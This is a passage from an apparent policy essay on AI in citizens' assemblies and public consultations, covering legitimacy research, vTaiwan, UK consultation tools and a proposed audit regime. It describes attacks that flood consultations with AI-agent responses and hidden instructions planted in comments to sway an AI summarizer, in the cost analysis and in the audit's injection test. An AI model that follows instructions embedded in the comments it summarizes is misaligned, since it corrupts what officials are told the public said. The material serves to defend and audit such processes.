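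The critics also object that a few large companies own the technology. These companies can use public consultations to improve their image, which the critics call "citizenwashing". Consultants who sell citizens' assemblies have a reason to adopt AI because it makes their work easier. The critics also think technology can hide a political problem. For example, the organizers of a Commission panel on studying and training abroad used an image generator to create portraits of the people the policy was meant to help. Several portraits showed women of color, who were mostly missing from the panel.

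Landemore replies that AI could let far more people deliberate than any assembly can seat, though she accepts that they wouldn't all join one discussion. Defenders can also point out that unions and parties have lost many members, as the critics acknowledge. A lottery can reach people whom no organization represents. And assemblies don't have to replace ordinary politics, as the Fort Collins ballot on the stadium site showed.

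The critics have a stronger case about ownership than about minipublics weakening unions and movements. Whoever controls the model can affect every step that relies on it, and a town that rents the model can do little about that. The claim about unions and movements is much harder to test, because it would require evidence that people became less politically active after taking part, or that officials listened less to organized groups. Participants in America in One Room followed the next election campaign more closely, which counts against the claim.

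Giving unions, parties and campaign groups a larger role would also bring back the unequal resources that lotteries are meant to offset. But these groups could check the convener's work, which individual participants seldom can. Someone who spent four minutes on Polis probably won't notice that a moderator has deleted their statement. A tenants' union whose members all asked for a rent cap would notice if the report didn't mention one, and it would have the staff to find out why.

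## Whether people accept the outcome as legitimate

Most people never compare a report with what participants said, though a tenants' union might reject one that left out its proposed rent cap. Most accept or reject the outcome on other grounds, such as whether their side won or how they feel about AI. Their reactions therefore don't settle whether the process deserved to be accepted.

### People who only hear about the AI

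Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people who matched the German adult population on age, sex, region and education. Each person read about six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarizing comments or checking facts. Three tasks, chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the other three as done by human moderators. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

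On seven-point scales, AI modestly lowered people's interest in taking part, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations), and the quality they expected, by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). The share who leaned toward taking part fell from 47 to 40 percent. People were especially wary of AI that summarized comments, organized arguments or combined opinions, which are the jobs conveners most want to give it. They rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same.

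The drop in interest was larger among people who were already more worried about AI's risks, growing by 0.13 points with each additional point of concern. By that estimate, someone about 2.3 points less worried than average would have been equally interested in either kind of deliberation. Among the 761 people who showed no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45 percent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

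A consultation on AI regulation that advertises its AI moderator could therefore lose some of the people most worried about AI. Quotas on age or education wouldn't bring them back, and a convener who would rather not hear from them has little reason to recruit them. But the survey measured only what people said they would do, and none of the respondents had seen the AI in use.

### People who have used it

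People who try these systems tend to be more positive. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiment preferred the AI's statements to those of amateur human mediators by a modest margin. In the charity experiment from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, participants liked having an AI facilitator even though it didn't make participation more equal. Those who cared most about the outcome were the least likely to want to do without one.

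*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares an AI facilitator for the whole group with one for individuals. Participants rated the group version higher on all eight questions. The largest difference, 0.44 standard deviations, was in whether they felt they were collaborating with it. All the differences were statistically significant except the one for whether it raised useful alternatives or counterarguments.

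Neither experiment had a human facilitator. Parisi and colleagues left one out of the charity experiment mainly because professionals cost too much for five-minute discussions. Their results therefore can't show whether people would choose AI over a trained person.

People who have used AI may rate it differently from people who have only heard about it, partly because of the experience and partly because of who takes part. People who refuse to deal with AI don't sign up for these experiments, so their ratings are missing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly inviting people to either an AI-run or a human-run event and counting how many stay away from each.

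Disclosing the use of AI can also lower trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews experiments in which readers preferred AI-written answers until they learned their source. Across 13 other experiments, people trusted individuals and organizations less when they disclosed using AI. None of this research was about deliberation, but if the effect holds there, people will rate conveners who hide their use of AI higher than those who disclose it.

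### How people react when they lose

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision "losers' consent". Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied it in *AI and Collective Decisions* with 181 US residents, who voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Every participant then learned that all three decisions had gone against them.

Some participants had spent 45 minutes the week before telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some also saw a chart that placed other interviewees by how much a language model thought they would support each proposal. They could click on a person to read about their experiences and hear them in their own voice. Among people who hadn't done the interview, the chart had these effects:

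| Measure | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 (borderline) |
| Sense that their input mattered | 0.29 (borderline) |
| Support for the policy itself | 0.10 (not significant) |

People trusted the decision more without changing their minds about the policy. The interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but among interviewees the chart raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees took losing harder because they had invested more. The estimate is uncertain because each of the four groups had fewer than 50 people, and the researchers compared interviewees who returned for a second session with new recruits.

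The decisions were also fake. The researchers chose which interviewees each person saw so that everyone would lose. A supporter of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw the reverse. This was a sensible way to study losing, but it means the chart increased trust in a result the researchers had fixed in advance. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real, then heard their own recording and rightly concluded that the profiles were genuine. The selection, however, was skewed. Another participant, who saw no chart, was closer to the truth in calling the process "rigged".

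A convener could use the same method to make a false consensus believable, because real voices are good evidence that somebody holds a view but not of how many people hold it.

### How outsiders judge a minipublic

Most of the people a decision affects took no part in the deliberation. The Living Library's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* summarizes research on the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and reports to other voters. On average, voters were unsure about these panels or leaned toward distrust, and describing how the panels worked didn't increase their trust. One result suggested that hearing about balanced testimony made people trust the panels less. The panels' reports still informed voters and changed some of their minds, largely regardless of whether they trusted the panels. Public distrust may therefore do little to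 limit the influence of a captured panel.

People also care about who sits on a panel. In two surveys for *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) asked UK residents (1,151 in the first, 576 in the second) which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. When the profiles for a climate assembly included both politics and concern about climate change, shared politics mattered most, followed by shared concern, and both mattered more than any demographic trait.

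Organizers often balance demographic traits and hope that a mix of opinions will follow. Kalayci and colleagues tested this by using the LEXIMIN algorithm to draw 40-person panels from the first survey's respondents. They then measured how far each panel's views on climate differed from those of the whole pool. Their averages translate into the number of seats that would have to change hands to match it:

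| Quotas | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None (simple random draw) | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
| Demographic traits and party | 3.6 |
| Demographic traits, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Only a quota on climate concern helped much. But volunteers can lie about their opinions more easily than about their age or address, so the traits that matter most to the public are among the hardest to check. The survey questions were about individual members, so the results don't show how much such a quota would raise trust in the assembly as a whole.

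### Do citizens have a claim to a human listener?

People could accept an AI-mediated result and still be wrong to do so. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) imagines a publicly owned chatbot that is free to everyone and debates public questions at least as well as a person. Pressly argues that even this chatbot couldn't be a partner in democratic deliberation. Two citizens who argue about a law both have to live under it, and each could have been born in the other's position. Neither is true of a chatbot. No court can punish it, and its user can close it at any time. Better technology wouldn't remove this objection, because the example already assumes the chatbot works well.

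Pressly criticizes AI that debates with citizens but accepts that software for collecting and analyzing comments may be useful. The argument that citizens are entitled to a human listener goes further. It holds that when a government asks people for their reasons, someone accountable for the decision should consider them, because otherwise people are only supplying data.

No minister has ever read 100,000 responses. Ministers rely on staff, and people can still be heard through an intermediary, as they can through an interpreter. The test is whether the AI brings people's reasons to a responsible official or replaces that official. A minister who reads only a list of themes and can't explain why the government rejected one of them hasn't listened, whether a person or a machine wrote the list.

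Weinberg adds that people should be able to trace how their contributions shaped the result. In one invented example, an AI files Spanish-language comments about care for undocumented residents under "access and affordability", and nobody involved can easily tell. Weinberg wants participants to be able to see how the software classified their comments and report mistakes. Tracing also lets officials check a doubtful theme against the comments behind it. Comments can remain anonymous, because a reference number is enough to trace them.

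Defenders of AI reply that small, slow processes exclude people too. Enríquez and colleagues point out that town halls favor people with free time, confidence and a talent for speaking, and shut out many shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. Official language also excludes people, because those who can't understand an invitation to take part don't get heard by a human either. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes an EU-funded project that uses AI to simplify texts for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that 92 to 96 percent of the sentences it assessed in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying.

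This is a good answer to anyone who treats the town hall as the ideal, but it doesn't make an AI-mediated process legitimate. In the German survey, AI put some people off too. Help with language can also go too far. Sharoff suggests that AI could turn personal stories into formal arguments, which might be taken more seriously. But chatbots already tend to replace experience with procedural points, and officials could instead learn to take stories seriously.

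The two sides also disagree about what participation does for citizens. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that assemblies build abilities that people keep only by practicing them. Pressly also worries that debating with software could worsen citizens' skills and expectations, even if they use it only to prepare. Revel's experiment, in which people had better discussions after talking to a chatbot, is some evidence against this, though it measured a single session, not years of habit.

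### Recommendations that officials adopt, pick over or ignore

Participants and outsiders also judge a process by what happens afterward. A survey experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, summarized by Longterm Wiki, found that minipublics made decisions seem more legitimate, mainly to people with little trust in politics. Most of that gain disappeared when decision-makers didn't follow the minipublic's recommendations.

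In 2014, volunteers from g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers in Taiwan, set up vTaiwan at a minister's request so the public could discuss new laws online. Its best-known case is the 2015 Polis conversation about Uber. The government wrote several points of agreement into its rules the following year, including insurance for drivers. Uber left Taiwan in early 2017 after heavy fines, then returned within months and worked with licensed car-rental companies.

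In 2018 vTaiwan's website reported that about 80 percent of its 26 cases had led to government action. That figure may overstate the public's influence, because ministries chose which issues to bring, could withhold any they weren't willing to lose, and didn't have to follow the results. vTaiwan later declined as the government developed its own online channels and the pandemic interrupted the volunteers' meetings. The volunteers revived it in 2023 to consult people about AI, with a grant from OpenAI's program on democratic input. OpenAI had even less obligation than the ministries to act on what the public said.

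In Bowling Green, the county drew a plan of nine initiatives from roughly 4,000 public ideas. In the Polis conversations that Gelauff studied, 84 percent of participants' statements had the support of most voters. If Bowling Green was similar, more than 3,000 of its ideas had majority support. Local leaders could then have found public backing for many different sets of nine initiatives, including one they had wanted all along. Polis users can agree with any number of ideas, so they don't have to choose between a convention center and a bus route. A list of the popular ideas that the county turned down, with its reasons, would reveal more about the public's influence than the plan it adopted.

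It is too early to judge California's consultation on AI and work. Departments have to use its findings only as far as they consider practicable. Weinberg reports that AI helped Fort Collins analyze more than 4,000 long responses on a disputed land-use question. Fort Collins gave its residents more power than California did, because the citizens' assembly's plan for the stadium site went to a binding public vote.

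### Why a quiet pilot proves little

If ignoring recommendations destroys trust, the natural remedy is to promise to follow them. But that also makes the process more worth attacking. An attack pays when

*u* × *d* × *V* > *C*

Here *u* is the chance that officials follow the result, *d* is how much the attack raises the chance of the result the attacker wants, *V* is what that decision is worth to the attacker, and *C* is the attack's cost, including the risk of getting caught.

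Suppose a casino license is worth $10 million to a company, and 17,000 fake responses would raise the chance of a favorable result by 20 percentage points. At the prices estimated earlier, AI agents could supply the responses for about $850, while renting real people's identities would cost between $34,000 and $238,000.

| Chance that officials follow the result | Expected gain | Do AI agents pay? | Do rented identities pay? |
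|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | Yes | No |
| 10% | $200,000 | Yes | At most of these prices |
| 50% | $1 million | Yes | Yes |

A county that requires proof of identity would probably see no attack on a pilot that officials are almost sure to ignore. If it then made the process nearly binding, the same check would no longer be enough. The pilot wouldn't have revealed this weakness, because the outcome mattered too little for attackers to pay people to use their identities. Attackers may also have a reason to leave a pilot alone, since an early attack would show the organizers what to fix.

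The known cases fit this pattern. The largest floods of submissions hit consultations on broadband, vaping and tobacco, where whole industries had money at stake. None of those consultations was binding, but flooding them was cheap enough to be worthwhile. The evidence is still weak, because investigators look hardest at important decisions and may miss manipulation elsewhere.

Higher stakes can also strengthen a process. More ordinary people take part when the result matters, so an attacker needs more fake accounts, and rival groups and reporters watch more closely. Elections, which decide far more than any consultation, rely on this scrutiny. A small online deliberation that suddenly gained real power would attract attackers at once, but rival groups and reporters might take years to start watching it closely.

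Conveners can reduce the danger from capture by dividing the power to decide. In Fort Collins, the assembly had real influence because its plan for the site reached the ballot, but an interest group that had captured the assembly would still have had to persuade the voters.

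## How to audit an AI-mediated deliberation

Voters can reject a bad plan, but they can't tell from a ballot whether it reflects what participants said. An outside auditor could check this if the convener keeps the right records from the start. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck, who helped develop a course on consulting the public with AI, proposes a standard: AI-assisted listening should stay faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let people trace and contest how it represents them, and feed into real decisions. These are good aims, but an auditor also needs tests that a convener can pass or fail. UK and EU rules don't supply them, so the auditor has to set the pass marks and should publish them before seeing any results.

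### Before the first comment

The convener should publish the question, the seed statements, the invitation method and a plan for the analysis before anyone takes part. The plan should state how many times the AI will run, which run will count, how the software will group participants and which subgroups the report will cover. The auditor later compares the plan with what happened. The convener fails if it didn't record a change or can't explain it, but a change isn't necessarily a failure. California's staff, for example, had a good reason to sort comments into themes when they couldn't count them.

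If the convener publishes the prompts and model version before voting closes, an attacker could use them to rehearse. The convener can instead give the auditor a sealed copy of the file and publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file. In practice, nobody can write a different file that produces the same hash. When the convener releases the file after voting closes, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the file is the original.

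The sealed copy should specify the exact model version and settings, and the convener should save everything the model later produces. Suppliers update and retire models, so an auditor may be unable to run the same one six months later. Even a planned upgrade can change the results. When developers changed the model in the software that the UK Department for Transport uses to sort consultation responses, they had to rework and retest their prompts (Department for Transport, *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation*, 2025).

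### While people are taking part

Moderators should log every contribution they reject, with its text, the time and the reason. The auditor gives a second moderator a random mix of accepted and rejected contributions, without revealing the original decisions, and compares the two moderators' decisions. Suppose the convener's moderators rejected 60 of 200 pro-casino statements and 30 of 200 anti-casino statements, while the second moderator, using the same rules, rejects about 30 from each side. The convener fails the audit unless it can explain the difference.

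The convener also needs to keep arrival times and internet addresses, because they are its evidence that the responses it discarded were fake. The UK health department withheld such data after its vaping consultation. An auditor with the data could apply the department's stated rule to every response. The department would fail the audit if the rule didn't exclude the same responses the department did, or if it also excluded responses from the other side that the department had kept.

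The log of AI runs has to include the abandoned ones. Otherwise a convener could keep trying prompts until it liked the summary and still pass many of the later tests. The supplier's bill gives the auditor a separate record of how much the convener used the model.

Participants can help too, if each gets a receipt number for finding their own comment in the final data. Suppose a convener deletes 50 of 4,000 comments. If 200 randomly chosen participants look for theirs, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one finds it missing. Receipts can't reveal comments the convener has added, so the auditor still has to check that participants are real.

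### Eight tests after voting closes

The auditor now needs the raw votes and comments, and a working copy of the software.

| Test | Records needed | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate groups and scores | Votes in order of arrival, code, settings | The published figures don't match, or the leading statements depend on the number of groups |
| Trace claims to comments, and comments to claims | Numbered comments and their links to themes | A claim has no support, or a view disappears without a published reason |
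| Shuffle the comments | Comments, prompts, original model | A main finding appears much less often than when the order stays the same |
| Use other models | Comments, prompts | A main finding depends on the model, and people who read the comments don't confirm it |
| Remove a participant or bloc | Votes and comments linked to accounts | The result changes far more than when the auditor removes a comparable group |
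| Plant minority views | Working copy of the whole system | The system loses more of them than the pass mark allows |
| Inject instructions | Working copy, written permission | An attack moves the statement further than an honest comment on the same side |
| Ask participants to ratify the text | Participant list, votes by subgroup | Most participants reject it, or a subgroup does and the report doesn't disclose this |

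To recalculate the groups in a Polis conversation, the auditor needs the earlier groupings as well as the final votes, because each update builds on the last. The convener therefore has to save those groupings. If the recalculated groups match the convener's exactly, the convener did the arithmetic correctly, but some of the votes could still be fake. The auditor should also try other numbers of groups. If a statement ranks in the top ten with two groups but not with three, the report shouldn't present it as firm common ground.

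### Tracing a claim back to the people who made it

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a May 2026 proposal, describes the most detailed tracing scheme. Software splits the group statement into short clauses and scores how closely each clause matches each contribution. It then rewrites the clause without a likely source to see whether it changes. The result might be that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced a clause, with a confidence of 0.78. Participants can look up which clauses their contribution affected, and anyone checking a clause can see the contributions behind it.

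The removal step is useful because a clause can resemble a comment that had no effect on it. But removing comments one at a time can miss the influence they had as a group. If 40 people ask for the same bus route, removing any one of their comments changes nothing, so the software would report that none of the 40 had any influence. An auditor would have to remove all 40 comments together.

The proposal also lets participants challenge the wording. In its hypothetical example, 200 people discuss transport and 12 of them want wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". The software scores the draft's coverage of the group's view at 0.52, below the suggested minimum of 0.7. One of the 12 then objects and chooses a better wording from several that the AI offers. Everyone gets three challenges per round, and members of underrepresented groups get more (almost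 five each for a group of 12). The 200 participants could therefore file more than 600 challenges in a round, so the proposal's target of answering each within four hours looks optimistic if people are angry about the draft.

The paper reports no trial of the scheme, so the costs are estimates too. Computing would cost about $8 for 500 participants and $800 for 50,000, but staff review would grow from half an hour to more than 24 hours.

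The Department for Transport's tool already has a simpler audit trail, in which the AI writes an explanation each time it creates or merges a theme. This can help an auditor find where a theme disappeared. But the explanation may be plausible and still have nothing to do with how the AI reached the result, so the auditor still has to read the comments.

Whoever reads the responses should label them before seeing the AI's labels. In the department's evaluation, the tool's F1 score was 0.75 against labels that people had assigned independently and 0.93 against labels that people had made by correcting the tool's own. The two tests used different consultations, so we can't attribute the whole gap to people deferring to the software. But the search for themes showed the same pattern. The tool found 75 percent of the themes that people had identified on their own (124 of 165), and 90 percent of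 the themes on lists that reviewers had made by editing the tool's list.

### How many responses to read

Suppose 2 percent of responses express a view, and the auditor reads *n* responses chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the view is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 150 responses, this is about 95 percent. If the auditor finds the view in the sample but not in the report, the convener has to explain why it left the view out.

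Finding a view is much easier than measuring how common it is. On average, 150 responses would include three that express it. An auditor who finds exactly three can conclude only that its true share is probably between 0.4 and 5.7 percent, which could mean 16 people out of 4,000 or 228. To estimate the share to within a margin *e*, with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / *e*²

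For a margin of one percentage point, *e* is 0.01 and *n* is 753. The estimate would then be somewhere around 1 to 3 percent, which is good enough to tell a small minority from a large one. The Department for Transport found that reviewers took between one and five hours per 100 responses, so the table includes the likely reading time:

| Goal, for views held by 2 percent | Responses to read | Hours |
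|---|---|---|
| Find one such view at least once | 150 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Find all of ten such views | About 260 | 2.6 to 13 |
| Estimate one view's share to within 1 point | 753 | 7.5 to 38 |
| Estimate it to within half a point | 3,012 | 30 to 151 |

The first two rows assume a 95 percent chance of success, and the second also assumes that the views occur independently. In smaller consultations, auditors can read somewhat fewer responses. With 4,000 responses in total, reading 634 would be enough for the third row.

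The department's rule is less demanding. The department advises reviewers who expect 15 main themes to start with 120 responses, which gives them about a 95 percent chance of seeing every theme. But this assumes that at least 5 percent of responses mention each theme. If only 2 percent mentioned each one, the chance of seeing all 15 would fall to about one in four. In the department's consultation on booking driving tests, the average question drew about 25,600 responses, so a view shared by more than 1,200 people could still fall below 5 percent.

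The tool looks separately for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights". According to the evaluation of the driving-test consultation, it found 100 percent of them. But reviewers compiled the final list by editing the tool's suggestions and reading a sample of the responses. If ten people out of 25,600 raised a point, someone who read 120 responses would have less than a 5 percent chance of seeing it. The score therefore shows that reviewers added nothing to the tool's list, and both may have missed the same rare points.

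When a consultation includes campaign responses, an auditor should sample each campaign and the remaining responses separately. In the water consultation, a random sample of 150 responses would include only about five from outside the campaigns.

Sampling by date also helps, because a bloc may arrive after officials have settled the list of themes. Makinson and colleagues began listing themes before the disability benefits consultation closed. After it closed, a reviewer checked Consult's labels on another 200 answers to each of the 17 questions. The F1 score was 0.85, slightly higher than before, so the early list still seemed to fit. In a comparison of subgroups, reviewers found no suitable theme for 4.4 percent of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.4 percent from people who didn't.

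### Running the software again

AI systems can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor first has to measure how much the results vary across identical runs. Suppose the finding that residents want a rent cap appears in 19 of 20 identical runs, but in only 11 of 20 runs with the comments shuffled. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, so the order of the comments must be affecting the summary. Zhu and colleagues' test suggests that most systems would pass this check, but shuffling is easy enough to try in every audit. The Department for Transport's tool shuffles the responses each time it looks for themes.

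Repeating the analysis with models from other companies can show that a finding depends on one model. When the models disagree, people should read the comments and decide. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all 18 models that Zhu and colleagues tested represented minority views less well. A majority vote among models can repeat an error they share. The Department for Transport uses such a vote to label responses, and all the models in the evaluated version came from Google's Gemini family.

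To measure a bloc's influence, the auditor removes the bloc and reruns the analysis. In the earlier Polis example, removing the ten opponents who formed their own group would raise the statement's score from 0.06 back to 0.71. That change wouldn't prove they cheated, so the auditor should compare it with the effect of removing other like-minded groups of ten. Removing ten people at random would be a poor comparison, because their views would partly cancel out.

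### Planting views and attacks

To test whether a system loses minority views, auditors can plant some in a copy of the data. They might add 20 comments that express one view to 980 real ones, then check whether the view survives in the list of themes, the labels and the summary. Different people, not a chatbot, should write the comments in their own words. The auditors then repeat the test with other views. If 30 planted views all survive, they can be about 95 percent confident that the system loses fewer than one in ten views of that kind.

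An auditor should plant both views that software flags as unusual and views that people think are uncommon, because these can be different. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the two groups of opinions overlapped by less than 10 percent. The software flagged one person's comment that AI helped them brew kombucha, but that person didn't think they held a minority opinion. Others felt alone in views that many people shared.

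Injection tests need a control, because any added comment can legitimately change a group statement. The auditor can add a hidden instruction favoring the casino to one copy of the data and an ordinary comment favoring it to another. Only the difference between the two results counts against the system. Gudiño and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison. The auditor should also adjust the attacks after seeing which ones fail, and should never test on the live system, where a successful attack would corrupt the real result.

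The Department for Transport's evaluation listed injection tests as ongoing work, though its tool had already analyzed 200,000 responses. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* suggests a related test for systems that trace each clause to its sources. The auditor adds paraphrases of existing comments, and the system fails if this changes more than 10 percent of the top three sources it lists for each clause.

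### Asking participants to ratify the text

Participants can spot mistakes that an auditor would miss, because they know what they meant. Under the May 2026 proposal, a random group of participants would comment on the draft, and all participants would then vote on the revised version, with a minimum turnout. The comment stage is useful because a final vote alone lets people reject a text but not correct it. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders held a final vote on every statement, so that stage has been tried in a real conflict.

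The ballot should ask participants whether the text represents their own view and, separately, whether it describes the whole group fairly, because someone who lost the argument could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The report should give turnout with both results. If 300 of 1,000 participants vote and 80 percent approve, only 24 percent of participants have endorsed the text, and those who disliked it may have been more likely to drop out before voting.

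Overall approval can also hide a group's objections. Suppose 171 of 180 drivers endorse a transport plan, but only 5 of 20 wheelchair users do. The plan has 88 percent support, although three-quarters of the wheelchair users rejected it. A convener should choose the subgroups before the vote, because otherwise it could report only the breakdowns that look good. Wheelchair users shouldn't necessarily get a veto, but an official reading the report needs to know that they objected.

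Some tools let people correct the AI much earlier. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch product that records small-group conversations on participants' phones and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can challenge its interpretation. The company claims almost 3,000 projects, but that figure doesn't show how often people caught an error. So far, Tessler and colleagues have only suggested letting participants correct the Habermas Machine's predictions of their rankings. Consultation Guru also points out that even a perfectly accurate analysis doesn't make up for an unrepresentative group.

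### When AI checks AI

An auditor could use another language model for much of this work, but models are poor judges of whether a summary represents someone. When Zhu and colleagues had language models rate the same summaries as people, with the same instructions, the correlation between the two sets of ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models do better on narrower questions. The Department for Transport used one to decide whether two themes meant the same thing, after a check against people's decisions in which it scored about 0.8 out of 1.

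An AI judge is least useful when it tends to make the same mistakes as the summarizer. Suppose a summary omits 100 points that participants made. A judge that catches 80 percent of errors would normally miss 20 of them. But if the judge, like the summarizer, also treats 70 of the omitted points as unimportant, it will miss at least those 70 and still rate the summary highly.

It is safer to have AI look for possible problems and let people decide. Tessler and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. The auditor should still read some comments that the AI didn't flag, because the AI would not flag a problem that falls in a shared blind spot.

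### Open data and participants' privacy

Outsiders can repeat an analysis only if they have the data, but full data can expose participants even after names are removed. A comment about a night shift at the only hospital in town may identify the nurse who wrote it. Votes can identify people too, because ten votes of agree, disagree or pass can form 59,049 combinations, and Bowling Green had only 7,890 participants. Someone who knows how a colleague voted on ten statements might find that colleague's row in the data and learn how they voted on everything else.

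Transport for London's *AI Public Disclosure Statement* says that the agency removes names, contact details and other identifying information before any AI tool processes people's comments. An auditor should check a sample to see whether any identifying information remains and whether the comments kept their substance, since a disability or a street name may be what makes a comment useful.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recommends letting participants choose who can see the links between their comments and the final text. It also recommends protecting published totals with differential privacy, which adds small random errors so that nobody can work out one person's answer. Errors too small to matter in a total of 4,000 could still hide a group of 12, so the totals would be least reliable for the minorities an audit is meant to protect.

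The best compromise is probably to give different people different access. The public would get totals and the comments that people agreed to publish, participants could trace their own contributions, and the auditor would see everything under a confidentiality agreement. Some people will still hold back if they know the auditor can trace their words. The public also has to trust the auditor, so it matters who chose them.

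### Who appoints and pays the auditor

The teams that built Consult and the Department for Transport's tool also evaluated them. They deserve credit for publishing some unflattering results. For example, according to the UK government's transparency record for Consult, the tool chose the same themes as a senior adviser 62 percent of the time in an early test, compared with 70 to 73 percent for two human reviewers. But a team that tests its own product chooses the tests and has a reason to want the product to succeed.

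An outside firm that wants more work from the convener has a reason to be lenient. The convener could pay into a fund and leave the choice of auditor to another body, such as a public audit office or a panel that includes groups likely to dislike the result. The contract should fix the fee in advance, let the auditor publish without the convener's approval, and bar the auditor from other work for the convener or the software's maker. These safeguards aren't specific to AI, and they may not stop a state audit office from favoring the state.

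A consultation on park benches doesn't need a full audit. In a few days, an auditor could recalculate the votes, read 150 responses and ask participants to ratify the text. The more expensive tests make sense when officials have promised to follow the result or an industry has a lot of money at stake. Conveners can misuse an audit. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* warns that they may display only the traces that make them look good, or offer people ways to object and then ignore the objections.

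### What the law requires

UK central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool covered by an official standard. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public bodies to do so, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* also recommends the standard to them rather than requiring it. A local council that uses AI to sort residents' comments therefore has no duty under the standard to publish a record.

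When a department complies, an auditor gets a record like the one for Consult, from May 2025, which names the model, describes each step and reports the early tests. It also classes the tool as "pre-deployment" and states that no appeals process exists because the tool makes no decisions. Complaints go to the department that ran the consultation. The Department for Transport's evaluation described the record for the department's own tool as drafted but not yet published.

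Even a complete record describes a tool in general, so it wouldn't show whether officials deleted a theme or changed the question in a particular consultation. This will matter more as people read fewer responses. DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response, although officials would still review the themes and how the tool sorted responses into them.

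Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so an official who checks and signs an AI summary doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote it. The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. These include systems meant to influence votes in elections and referendums, but not systems that do ordinary sorting of consultation responses.

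Under the Gunning principles of UK consultation law, which the Supreme Court endorsed in 2014, a public body must consult while its plans can still change, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously take the responses into account. A court could overturn a decision if officials ignored what people said. But the principles predate AI summaries and don't specify whether reading one is enough. The UK government's record for Consult acknowledges legal concerns about ensuring that officials still read and consider all responses.

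None of these rules expressly requires a convener to release raw votes, keep a log of rejected comments, hold a ratification vote or let an outsider rerun the software. A town that wants an audit has to write these requirements into its purchase contract with the software supplier.
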